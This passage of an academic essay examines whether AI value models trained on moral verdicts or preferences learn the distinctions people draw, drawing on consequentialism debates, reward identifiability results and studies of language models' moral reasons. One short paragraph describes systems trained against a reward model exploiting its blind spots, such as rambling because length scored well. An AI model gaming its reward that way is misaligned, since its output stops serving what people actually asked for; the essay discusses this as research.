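A theory can also fail because its verdicts depend on which other options are available. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, borrow an example from Amartya Sen in which it is rude to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium one is the biggest, so only the small one is polite. No single ranking of the pieces fits both verdicts.

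We could describe the options more fully, as "the medium piece when there is a bigger one" and "the medium piece when there isn't". Dietrich and List show that if each option's description includes the full choice it belongs to, then for any set of verdicts, some ranking fits them. But then no option appears in two different choices, so the ranking only restates the verdicts.

Paul Hurley goes further in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), arguing that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics have no counterpart that gives the same verdicts and is a substantive form of consequentialism. Whether he is right depends heavily on what counts as "substantive".

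### One theory in two notations?

If the rewriting works for a theory, Dreier thinks that the original and its counterpart are a single theory in two notations, like one temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. His example is John Rawls, who held that equality helps to make an act right without making its outcome good. Someone else might say that equality helps to make the act right by making its outcome good. Dreier thinks that the two would soon realise that they disagreed only about how to use the word "good". He draws on Foot's idea that we have no clear notion of a good outcome apart from our notion of what to choose.

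Portmore, who also consequentializes, rejects this conclusion. He says that "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right", and so two theories can agree on every verdict and still be rivals. He wants to restate common-sense morality as a consequentialist theory because he thinks that version explains its verdicts better. If Dreier is right, neither version can explain the verdicts better, because both give the same explanation under different labels.

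Some ordinary judgments count against Dreier. A mother might think that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. If that makes sense, as it seems to, then our idea of which outcome to prefer can differ from our idea of what to do. Dreier could reply that a consequentialized theory uses "better" in a different sense. But then "better" may mean little more than "to be chosen", in which case saying that we should choose the better outcome explains nothing.

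W. D. Ross raised the Euthyphro question about promises. He held that if breaking a promise is a bad thing to happen, it is bad because it is wrong, whereas a consequentialist has to say that it is wrong because it is bad. In the case of the five killings, we chose the −10 to match the verdict the constraint had already given. That doesn't prove that an act's wrongness always explains its badness, since someone might have independent grounds for ranking their own killings so low, but the consequentializer needs to supply those grounds.

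Christopher Howard thinks that the obvious way for consequentializers to explain why some killings are wrong gives the wrong reason. Killing someone to stop the mafia from killing five others seems wrong because the victim is not ours to use. An agent who gives special weight to killings she commits herself appears to be concerned with keeping her own hands clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that a reason can come from something indirectly. The victim's value might give the agent a duty to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill him, and that preference might explain why the killing is wrong. This answers the charge that consequentializers must leave the victim out, but it also makes the preference seem like an unnecessary step, because a Kantian would derive the prohibition directly from the victim's value.

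I think Portmore has the stronger position, at least for theories whose supporters have views about why acts are right or wrong. Dreier's account suits someone who only wants to know how to act.

### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List offer a way to record more of a theory than its verdicts. They represent it by the properties it treats as relevant and by how it weighs them. For each choice K, the theory picks out a set of relevant properties, N(K). If x is one of the options, N(x, K) is the set of those properties that x has. A weighing relation, written ⊵, says which sets of properties defeat or tie with which others. An option is permissible if its set defeats or ties with the set of every available option:

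R(K) = {x in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in K}

They apply this to a case from Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, and he offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by called Jim kills the other one. According to one theory, the only relevant property of an option is how many people die, and fewer deaths defeat more, so Jim must accept. Another theory adds a second relevant property, that the option involves a killing by the person choosing, and any set that includes it loses to any set that doesn't. By this theory Jim must refuse. (With scores of −10 and −1 the options would tie, since the captain's ten killings also total −10.)

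The two theories about Jim disagree in their verdicts, but others differ only in structure. Ethical egoists say that people should do what is best for themselves. We can represent this by making Ann's welfare the relevant property when Ann chooses, and Bob's when Bob chooses. Or we can say that the same property, the chooser's own welfare, matters whoever is choosing. Both versions give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List show that we can always replace a theory like the first, in which the relevant properties vary, with one in which they never do, although these properties may then have to depend on the situation as well as on the option.

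Dietrich and List compare this with Quine's claim that the same observations can fit more than one scientific theory. People who regard a scientific theory as only a tool for prediction don't much mind which of those theories we pick, and Dreier has a similar attitude to moral theories. Dietrich and List side with those who think the choice matters.

Their representation clearly distinguishes Models A and B, even over the eight cases of harm, consent and broken promises. Both models treat the same three features as relevant, but B counts consent in favour of a harmless act and A doesn't. Models A and C have the same representation if we treat breaking a promise and not breaking one as a single consideration.

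The representation is less helpful with the five killings. Someone who believes in a constraint with a threshold and a consequentializer who uses −10 and −1 can both treat the number of killings the chooser commits and the number other people commit as the relevant properties, and weigh them in exactly the same way. Their theories then have the same representation, as Dreier would expect, even though the consequentializer thinks a killing is wrong because its outcome ranks low, while the believer in the constraint thinks the outcome ranks low because the killing is wrong. To separate the theories, we would have to add "has an outcome that nothing outranks" as a relevant property in its own right.

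Whether we should add it depends on which properties we are willing to consider. Dietrich and List admit that we can't avoid some choice of this sort. If we allow properties such as "being this option in this choice", we can represent any set of verdicts by a theory with only one relevant property per option, but that theory will explain nothing.

### Parfit's mountain

In these examples, a philosopher starts with one theory and constructs another to match it. Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that three rival traditions had reached the same verdicts independently, and he described their supporters as climbing the same mountain on different sides. The three were a Kantian theory based on the principles that everyone could rationally will, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, based on the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a form of consequentialism based on the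 principles that would make things go best. Parfit argued that in their best versions these theories pick out the same principles and so condemn the same acts.

The three theories would still explain a wrong act differently. Suppose a landlord lies to a tenant about a gas leak. A contractualist would say the lie is wrong because the tenant could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A consequentialist would say it is wrong because things would go worse if people accepted such a principle. Both would agree that the landlord wrongs the tenant, but only the contractualist would appeal to her objection to explain why.

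Parfit's claim is controversial, partly because he had to revise all three theories to make them agree, and a Kantian may not recognise the revised version as Kantian. Dietrich and List note that even if he was wrong about these three, theories can still give the same verdicts for different reasons. Hurley's argument doesn't refute Parfit, because Parfit's consequentialism assesses principles by their results, while consequentializers rank the outcomes of individual acts.

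### What a ranking keeps and what it loses

Suppose a value model has learned only the ranking for the five killings. It scores the agent's own killing at −10 and each killing by someone else at −1, adds up the scores for each option, and returns "wrong" for any option that another outranks. It reproduces every verdict within the range where the scores fit the constraint. It also ranks the wrong options against each other, which a bare list of verdicts would not do.

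Some of what the ranking adds is arbitrary, however. Suppose each killing by others scores −1. Whether the agent's own killing scores −10 or −100, the agent may not kill one person to prevent five killings by others. But the two scores give different verdicts on an act that would certainly prevent the five killings and has a 10% chance of killing a bystander. The act's expected score is −1 with the first score and −10 with the second, while doing nothing scores −5. Maximizing expected score therefore requires the act in the first case and forbids it in the second. This matters because some philosophers, such as Seth Lazar, consequentialize so that they can apply their theories to uncertain choices.

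The model doesn't distinguish a forbidden act from a bad outcome. It assigns −10 when Jim kills one person and also when the captain kills ten while Jim is tied to a chair, though only the first case includes anything Jim was forbidden to do. Comparing options doesn't restore the distinction. If Jim could have prevented one of the captain's killings by shouting but kept quiet, the model returns "wrong" because a better option was available. It returns "wrong" for the same reason when he shoots someone to save five. A believer in the constraint would say that Jim failed to help when he kept quiet, but that when he shot someone he did what nobody may do to another person.

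The ranking also omits the reasons for each verdict. People could adopt the same −10 because the victim has a claim against being killed, because they don't want to kill anyone themselves, or because they believe that God forbids killing. Someone who relied on God's prohibition would have a reason to reconsider the number if she lost her faith, while someone who was thinking of the victim would not. We couldn't tell from the ranking which of them had written it.

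## What training on verdicts leaves undetermined

Developers cannot ask people about every possible case, so they train a value model on a sample of judgments and hope it extends the pattern correctly. But many models can fit the same sample and still disagree about new cases. Even if the data determined the verdict on every possible case, it would not determine how the model reaches those verdicts, and two models that reach the same verdicts in different ways can start to disagree after further training.

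### What comparisons reveal about scores

Developers often ask people which of two options is better instead of asking for a verdict on each. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives every option a numerical score, or reward. The usual training method, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that people choose option a over option b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

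where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards. With rewards of 2 and 1 the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.731, because the formula contains only the difference between them. As *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) notes, a learner can therefore identify the rewards only up to an additive constant. More comparisons of the same kind would not help.

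A model can pick the better of two options without the missing constant, but it needs the constant to classify whether an act is wrong, because that requires a cut-off. For example, someone who would rather be lied to than robbed may still think lying is wrong.

The constant can also differ between topics. Suppose people compare lies with lies and thefts with thefts, but never a lie with a theft. Adding 100 to the reward of every lie changes no difference within either group, but it may change whether the model scores a given lie below a given theft. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes from classical results on choice that learned scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect.

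Because people disagree, some reward models learn a spread as well as an average for each option. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise choices determine neither, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The remedy is to also ask how likely an option is to clear each of two fixed thresholds. If judgments of an act follow a bell curve, with 84% above 0 and 50% above 1, their average is 1 and their standard deviation is about 1. These threshold questions are much closer to verdicts than to comparisons.

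People's mistakes can help determine the rewards behind their choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that if people never erred, rewards of 2 and 1 would produce exactly the same choices as rewards of 20 and 10. But if people err at the rates the formula gives, they choose the better option 73.1% of the time in the first case and more than 99.99% of the time in the second, so their error rate shows how far apart the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length would also remove the free constant, because one stretch can be empty, with a total reward of 0. However, this requires unlimited data and people whose errors fit the formula exactly.

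Real people also choose things out of habit or without looking closely. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for this by writing the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = attention × (difference in reward) + default

where the default is a pull toward one option regardless of its reward. A probability of 0.731 corresponds to log-odds of 1. We get 1 if attention is 1, option a is better by 1 and there is no default. We also get 1 if attention is 1, option a is *worse* by 1 and the default favours it by 2. With suitable defaults, any rewards at all fit the choices. If we rule out defaults, the option that people choose more often must have the higher reward, because attention can't be negative, but we still don't know how much higher.

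Other kinds of evidence can distinguish between rewards that fit the same verdicts. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model given only people's choices cannot adapt to a new person's rewards, even with unlimited data, but that it can if it is also given how long they took to choose. Response time is a modest example of the further evidence Quine wanted for choosing between equivalent grammars, although the rewards it distinguishes here are not fully equivalent, since they would lead to different choices in other situations.

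### Different rewards for the same conduct

Researchers can also try to infer rewards from what people do, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. An early limit on it comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Suppose that an act takes someone from state s to state s′ and earns reward R. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the end of the story, and replace R with

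R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The acts that maximise the total discounted reward stay the same. This replacement is called potential-based shaping.

For example, a man finds a wallet in the street. He can walk to the police station, and once there he can hand the wallet in or take it home. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the station and 0 everywhere else.

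| Step | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk from the street to the station | 0 | 9 − 0 | 9 |
| Hand in the wallet | 10 | 0 − 10 | 0 |
| Take the wallet home from the station | 0 | 0 − 10 | −10 |

If he hands the wallet in, his total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R′. If he walks to the station and then takes the wallet home, his total is 0 under R and 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 under R′. Φ adds an amount when he enters a state and, after discounting, subtracts the same amount when he leaves. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan and is 0 here.

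R and R′ are very different accounts of what matters, though. R rewards him for returning the wallet, whereas R′ rewards him for the walk, gives him nothing for returning the wallet, and penalises him for taking it home. Someone who watched only his actions could not tell which reward he was maximising.

The exact form of the addition matters. If we added 9 to his reward each time he arrived at the station and subtracted nothing when he left, he would do best to walk in and out forever. That would total about 47, compared with 18 for handing in the wallet on his first visit. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that lack the shaping form. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, only additions of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best acts.

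*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the limit more precise for people who usually choose better acts but sometimes choose others. In a fixed environment, their behaviour identifies the reward except for reward shaping and changes in cases that never arise.

Those untested cases are more worrying than shaping, and even a small change of circumstances can create them. Suppose a medicine cures half of the patients who take it and harms the other half. One reward function gives 10 for a cure and −10 for harm, and another gives −10 for a cure and 10 for harm. Prescribing the medicine is worth 0 on average under both, so we cannot tell from doctors' decisions to prescribe it which function they are using. If chemists then improve the medicine so that it cures everyone, prescribing it is worth 10 under one function and −10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that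 this can happen to every act whose chances of producing each outcome have changed. A learner that knows only the average worth of each act in the old environment may assign it any worth in the new one. Their theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the act. A developer who can ask people to compare a cure with harm will avoid this mistake.

Economists have a similar problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past purchases are little help in predicting how people would respond to a lower tax. Economists predicted the response by first estimating what car owners want, assuming they choose rationally. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust list among the basic challenges that economics and machine learning share.

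When developers train another system to score highly on a reward model, they steer it toward outputs about which the preference data contain little information, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). For instance, if the reward model has learned that longer answers tend to be better, the system will learn to ramble. A reward model that agrees with people on 95% of held-out comparisons could still be wrong about every comparison of some rare kind, and training rewards the system for finding that kind.

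Training on varied sources can reduce this problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) assumes that features such as length vary from source to source, while the features that determine the reward keep the same relationship to it. Under this and some further conditions, a learner can identify the features that matter, but only up to an invertible transformation. For example, it might record kindness on a reversed scale.

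Almost none of the gap remains if a reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Model B*'s score has this form, so three well-chosen answers to "how much worse?" would fix its weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a fairly small number of such graded comparisons would determine a reward of this form in all cases, but that in practice people generally don't know whether the reward has this form.

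### Values or mistakes?

So far we have mostly assumed that people pursue their values reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a way of acting. They suppose that an observer knows what the person would do in every situation and has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

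Any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Consider a woman who gives a tenth of her income to famine relief. Perhaps she wants fewer people to starve and acts sensibly. But her conduct fits three other explanations equally well:

- She cares about nothing, and this is just how she behaves.
- She values each thing she does for its own sake, and is perfectly rational.
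- She wants more people to starve, and always does the opposite of what would serve her aims.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. The first two bullets are very simple by this measure, because each is little more than a list of the woman's behaviour, and any complete explanation must contain enough information to generate that list. The last bullet is hardly longer than the sensible explanation, since it only reverses the reward and the planner.

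The sensible explanation is probably longer than the first two, because it has to include her actual biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of these effects. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal, and the results about length assume a reasonable programming language. But the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the right explanation. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observing behaviour can't supply. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they presumably share some assumptions of this kind.

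A value model can still predict people's verdicts, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything. The difficulty comes when developers want the model to leave out people's mistakes. A judge who is lenient toward good-looking defendants may believe that looks matter, or she may believe that they don't and fail to act on that belief. Two models could match all of her verdicts but differ in which ones they would correct. On Jackson's account, a model must make the right corrections in order to track wrongness itself.

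Any assumption we choose will be somewhat false, so the inferred reward may still be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, while psychologists find that people discount the near future more steeply. If someone plans in January to save her March pay but then spends it on payday, these methods will treat her as having acted at random or changed her values. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from several standard assumptions before the inferred reward goes wrong. They note that a false reward may be good enough for copying someone's behaviour, but not for finding out what they want.

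### Inferring values from other values

People predict each other's values in situations that have never come up. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin but is confident that he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom. To predict this, de Font-Reaulx only needs to assume that the cousin cares about his health and knows what scorpions do, even without having seen him run from one.

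His point is that many of our values are instrumental, meaning that we value one thing because we expect it to lead to another. This gives an observer a way to calculate values that nobody has demonstrated. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks that a vaccine would lower her risk of flu from 40% to 10%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to her is

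(−100 × 0.1) − (−100 × 0.4) = 30

If she hears of a nasal spray that lowers the risk to 5%, we can predict that she will rate it at 35. If she learns that she is immune, her ratings of the vaccine and the spray will both fall to 0. A utility function in the economist's sense could record her rating of 30 for the vaccine, but not that she wants the vaccine *because* she doesn't want the flu, so it would give us no reason to revise that rating.

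De Font-Reaulx argues that this structure makes value learning much more tractable than researchers tend to think, even for unprecedented catastrophes. It narrows the gap, but less than he suggests. Miriam's vaccination also fits the hypothesis that she wants the flu and believes that vaccines cause it, so the calculation has to start from an assumption about her beliefs or her aims. He accepts part of this when he asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they think it is harmless. His method also works best for values that are means to an end. Someone who believes in the constraint against killing does not avoid killing in order to reduce the number of killings, so we could not work out their verdict from how much they dislike deaths.

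He is also too quick to dismiss statistical prediction for cases without precedent. A model trained on enough text about scorpions and about bedrooms has plenty of relevant evidence, and it might learn the instrumental connections from it.

### Two weights, one function

Suppose now that we have settled every verdict. The smallest network that can still vary inside multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another:

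y = w₂ · w₁ · x

One network has weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and another has (10, 0.1). Both products are 1, so both networks return y = x for every input. They differ only in the value between the two multiplications, which is x in the first network and 10x in the second.

Developers then train both networks on one more example, with input 1 and target output 0. The error is half the squared difference between output and target, or y²/2, where y is the output. Training computes how fast the error rises with each weight, which is y · w₂ for the first weight and y · w₁ for the second, and subtracts 0.001 times that rate from the weight.

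| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Rates | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) |
| Weights after | (0.999, 0.999) | (9.9999, 0.09) |
| Output for input 1 | 0.998 | 0.900 |

The same training update lowered the second network's output about fifty times as much as the first's. For a small step, the output falls by roughly 0.001 × (w₁² + w₂²), which is 0.002 for the first network and 0.100 for the second. If "wrong" means an output of at least 0.95, the first network still labels this case wrong and the second no longer does, although they agreed on every possible case before the update.

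With enough repetitions of this example, both outputs would approach 0, so these two networks differ only temporarily. Training can lead larger networks to many more outcomes, and two such networks could diverge permanently. Either way, a claim that two models match on all possible cases applies only to their current weights and may no longer be true after more training.

### An elephant in the hidden layer

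Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the same freedom in networks with many weights. In a two-layer linear network, w₁ and w₂ become matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, and the output stays the same for every input. To get from our first network to our second, we used Q = 10.

The values between the two layers are the network's representation of the input. Researchers often compare representations by listing how similar the network's internal responses are for every pair of inputs. If a network's internal responses to two thefts were similar to each other and different from its response to a lie, we would naturally say that it groups the thefts together.

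Braun and colleagues show that these similarities can vary independently of what the network computes. They took a network that sorts items into a hierarchy and chose weights that made its internal responses, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still did the task as well as before. Conversely, changing only the second layer can change what a network computes without changing its representation. They also let the weights drift randomly among settings that give the same answers, and a simple decoder trained on the original representation soon failed. Measurements taken inside a language model could mislead in the same way.

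Nonlinear networks can also differ internally while giving the same answers. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that those neurons' responses to 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its answers to the training images stayed the same, though it might answer differently on new ones. Other changes preserve the output exactly for every input, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues used such changes to scramble the similarities between the network's responses to different images.

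### Why trained networks may be more alike

Networks trained in the ordinary way often develop similar representations, and Braun and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose small random errors affect a network's weights. If w₂ rises by 0.01, the output for input 1 goes from 1 to 1.01 in the (1, 1) network, but from 1 to 1.1 in the (10, 0.1) network. In general, the expected damage grows with the squared size of the internal responses plus the squared size of the output weights, which in our example is w₁² + w₂². If the product of the weights has to be 1, the smallest possible sum is 2, and only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) achieve it.

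In larger linear networks, too, those that best withstand errors in their weights can differ only by a rotation or reflection of their internal responses, which leaves every similarity between those responses unchanged. Common training methods may push networks toward these solutions because they favour small weights, either because developers penalise large ones or because of how gradient descent works. Two value models that learned from the same verdicts could then be much more alike inside than the elephant example suggests. Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias of some training methods, not a general law, and warn against assuming that networks that compute the same thing also represent it the same way.

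Less reassuringly, they also found that neither good performance on new data nor resistance to input noise favours any particular representation. Resistance to input noise does settle how a linear network treats kinds of input that were absent from training, but only by making the network ignore them. If everyone in the training cases kept their promises, such a network would give no weight to breaking a promise.

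Even where networks converge, they may not converge on anything like human distinctions. Suppose a linear value model has a single output, a score for how wrong an act is. Braun and colleagues' equations imply that in the most robust version of this model, the internal response to each training case is proportional to its score. A theft and a broken promise with the same score therefore produce the same internal response and can no longer be told apart. A model that had to report harm and promise-breaking separately would have to keep both. Nonlinear networks usually need intermediate steps, so they will probably keep more than the score, but training on verdicts alone does nothing to preserve distinctions that don't help predict those verdicts.

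## What experiments show about the distinctions language models draw

Networks can reach the same verdicts in different ways, so researchers have looked for other evidence of the distinctions language models draw. Some have asked models for their reasons, and others have intervened on the models' internal workings. No model in these experiments matched people on every case, so the experiments offer only indirect evidence about how a model that did could still differ from people.

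### The same verdict for a different reason

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge the same 500 cases and give their reasons. The cases came from ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios, with 100 from each of its five parts: everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all of which now have successors, and four smaller open models. The three larger models, which the researchers call frontier models, agreed with the majority of the human judges on 88.3% to 88.9% of the cases.

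In the part on everyday wrongdoing, each judge who considered an act wrong also ticked one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The list goes back to W. D. Ross. To compare two judges, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles both ticked by the number at least one ticked. If one judge ticks harm and respect and the other ticks harm and truthfulness, they share one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33.

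| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday wrongdoing: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Excuses: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Excuses: what is wrong with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice: reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In the last two rows, each judge picked one option, so the figures are how often two judges picked the same one.

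Two people reach an overlap of only 0.420, so the overlap of 0.350 between people and models is weak evidence that they judge on very different grounds. In every row, a person's agreement with a model is between 83% and 89% of their agreement with another person. The frontier models stand out much more for how closely they agree with each other, perhaps because their developers train them on similar text.

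The 0.350 also combines results from the frontier models and the weaker open ones, and Machidon and colleagues give no separate figure for cases where the person and the model reached the same verdict. That figure would be the most relevant here, because different reasons are less surprising when the person and the model also disagree about the verdict.

Some differences between people and models are systematic. Both cited harm most often, but the frontier models ticked respect more often (25.7% of their ticks, compared with 18.4% for people), while people more often ticked promise-keeping and truthfulness. The largest difference was over excuses. In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked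 it as morally wrong. Across all excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

If the models reject the driver's excuse because of the theft, their verdict should change when the excuse involves no theft. Suppose the driver says he doesn't have to pay because he borrowed the car. This excuse is just as irrelevant, but a model that had responded only to the theft might accept it.

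Another case in the study comes close to this test. Someone says they don't have to walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. There is nothing wrong with having walked the dog, yet only one model accepted the excuse, and several rejected it and marked it morally wrong. Those models may have been condemning the neglect of the dog, and in the other case the failure to pay the toll. The option "morally wrong" is ambiguous about what is wrong, so people and models may have chosen different options partly because they read them differently.

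Machidon and colleagues also found that Claude and Gemini matched the majority's verdicts almost equally often, at 88.9% and 88.7%, although Gemini's reasons were noticeably further from people's. This is close to the coextension problem but not quite an instance of it, because two models with nearly the same score can still disagree on many cases if they make their mistakes on different ones.

### When people disagree with each other

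Each case had three annotators, and two annotators of the same case gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time. When the three split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so if *s* is the share of cases with a split, the rate of agreement between pairs is 1 − 2*s*/3. Setting this equal to 0.881 gives *s* ≈ 0.18, assuming that every case had three usable verdicts. A model that gave the majority's verdict on every case would therefore contradict one of the three annotators on about 18% of cases.

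In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that finding better annotators would not be enough to solve this problem. Reasonable people disagree about most moral problems that are sufficiently complex. Different ways of combining their verdicts can give different answers, and the combined verdicts may be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. The majority verdicts of the three judges of harm, consent and promises had a similar defect, since they expressed a view that none of the judges held. Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

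Disagreement over reasons is an even bigger obstacle to measuring whether a model shares human distinctions. If two people who both call an act wrong tick quite different principles, there is no single human set of reasons for the model to match. We can still compare the model's differences from people with their differences from each other, and the figures in the table show that the model's are only slightly larger. But five annotators with a broadly Central European background are too few to show how much people in general differ. If a wider pool disagreed more, the models' choices might fall well within the human range.

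### How many considerations can a model name?

Multiple-choice answers show which principles a model selects, but not what it would have mentioned without prompting. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas and weighted each from −3 to 3. Another language model then checked which criteria each tested model's reasoning met.

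These scores are meant to be independent of the verdict. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance. The benchmark is therefore a useful complement to counting matching verdicts, but a high score doesn't show whether a model reaches the same conclusions as people.

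The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest. They did best at avoiding harmful advice, where they satisfied 72.0% to 85.5% of the criteria. They did much worse at explaining how different considerations bear on each other, with scores from 26.9% to 65.1%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought that comparing models' ordinary answers with philosophers' lists made the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had been asked to list everything that might matter in a dilemma, which an ordinary answer does not do. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the same task as the philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had included, compared with 68.2% to 71.9% for the same models' ordinary answers.

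The models also named many considerations that the philosophers hadn't. Zhu and Lazar compared eleven models on 100 dilemmas and counted 5,748 considerations that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only a philosopher had, or about five additions and two omissions per model for each dilemma. They had picked dilemmas where the models seemed to have missed the most from the philosophers' lists, so the models' surplus may be larger on other dilemmas.

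Most of this surplus concerns practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, rather than what makes an act right or wrong. This category accounts for 2,559 of the models' extra items and 542 of the philosophers'. The philosophers had slightly more extra items on consequences (917 against 878), while the models had more on duties, rights and autonomy (397 against 237). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the surplus may not count as moral considerations.

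Listing considerations may also be too easy a test. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were probably trained on enough writing about ethics to list the points people usually raise, and it seems unlikely that they are nearly equal in moral judgment. The count also relies on language models to match differently worded items that make the same point.

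Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. When they had language models rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, the average score of ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some rise was inevitable, because general criteria are easier to meet. But the result shows that scores depend heavily on how the criteria are worded, which is a reason for caution about both the low and the high scores.

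These findings are compatible with those of Machidon and colleagues. A model may include promise-keeping in a long list of things that matter and still omit it when selecting the principles behind its own verdict. If so, the model can distinguish breaking a promise from causing harm, but gives that distinction less weight than people do. For someone worried about how a model will judge new cases, this difference in weight matters more than whether the model can name the consideration.

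### Stated and operative reasons

A stated reason is one that a judge gives for a verdict, and an operative reason is one that helped produce it. The two can differ in people too. For example, a manager who rejects a candidate for her accent may sincerely cite her lack of experience. Machidon and colleagues say they compared only stated reasons. Zhu and Lazar also say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

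Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 39% assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, but none investigated whether the verdicts were really based on the justifications the models gave.

Chiu and colleagues come a little closer, because they scored the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. This text can influence the answer, since a language model generates each word based on the words before it, but the consideration that decided the answer may never appear there. For closed models such as GPT-5, they had only summaries of the text. Models with better reasoning tended to give better final answers after correcting for length (r = 0.47), but with so few models this could be chance. A correlation across models also can't show that a particular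 answer depended on the reasoning before it.

A more direct test is to change the feature that the model cites and see whether the verdict changes. If a model condemns an act and cites a broken promise, we can remove the promise from the story and ask again. A changed verdict would show that the promise mattered, but the promise may still have mattered even if the verdict stays the same. For example, if the act also harmed someone who had not consented, *Model B* would call it wrong with or without the broken promise, though its score would drop from 3 to 1 without it.

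Researchers can run the same kind of test inside a model by altering an internal signal without changing the description of the case. They first have to know which signals to look for.

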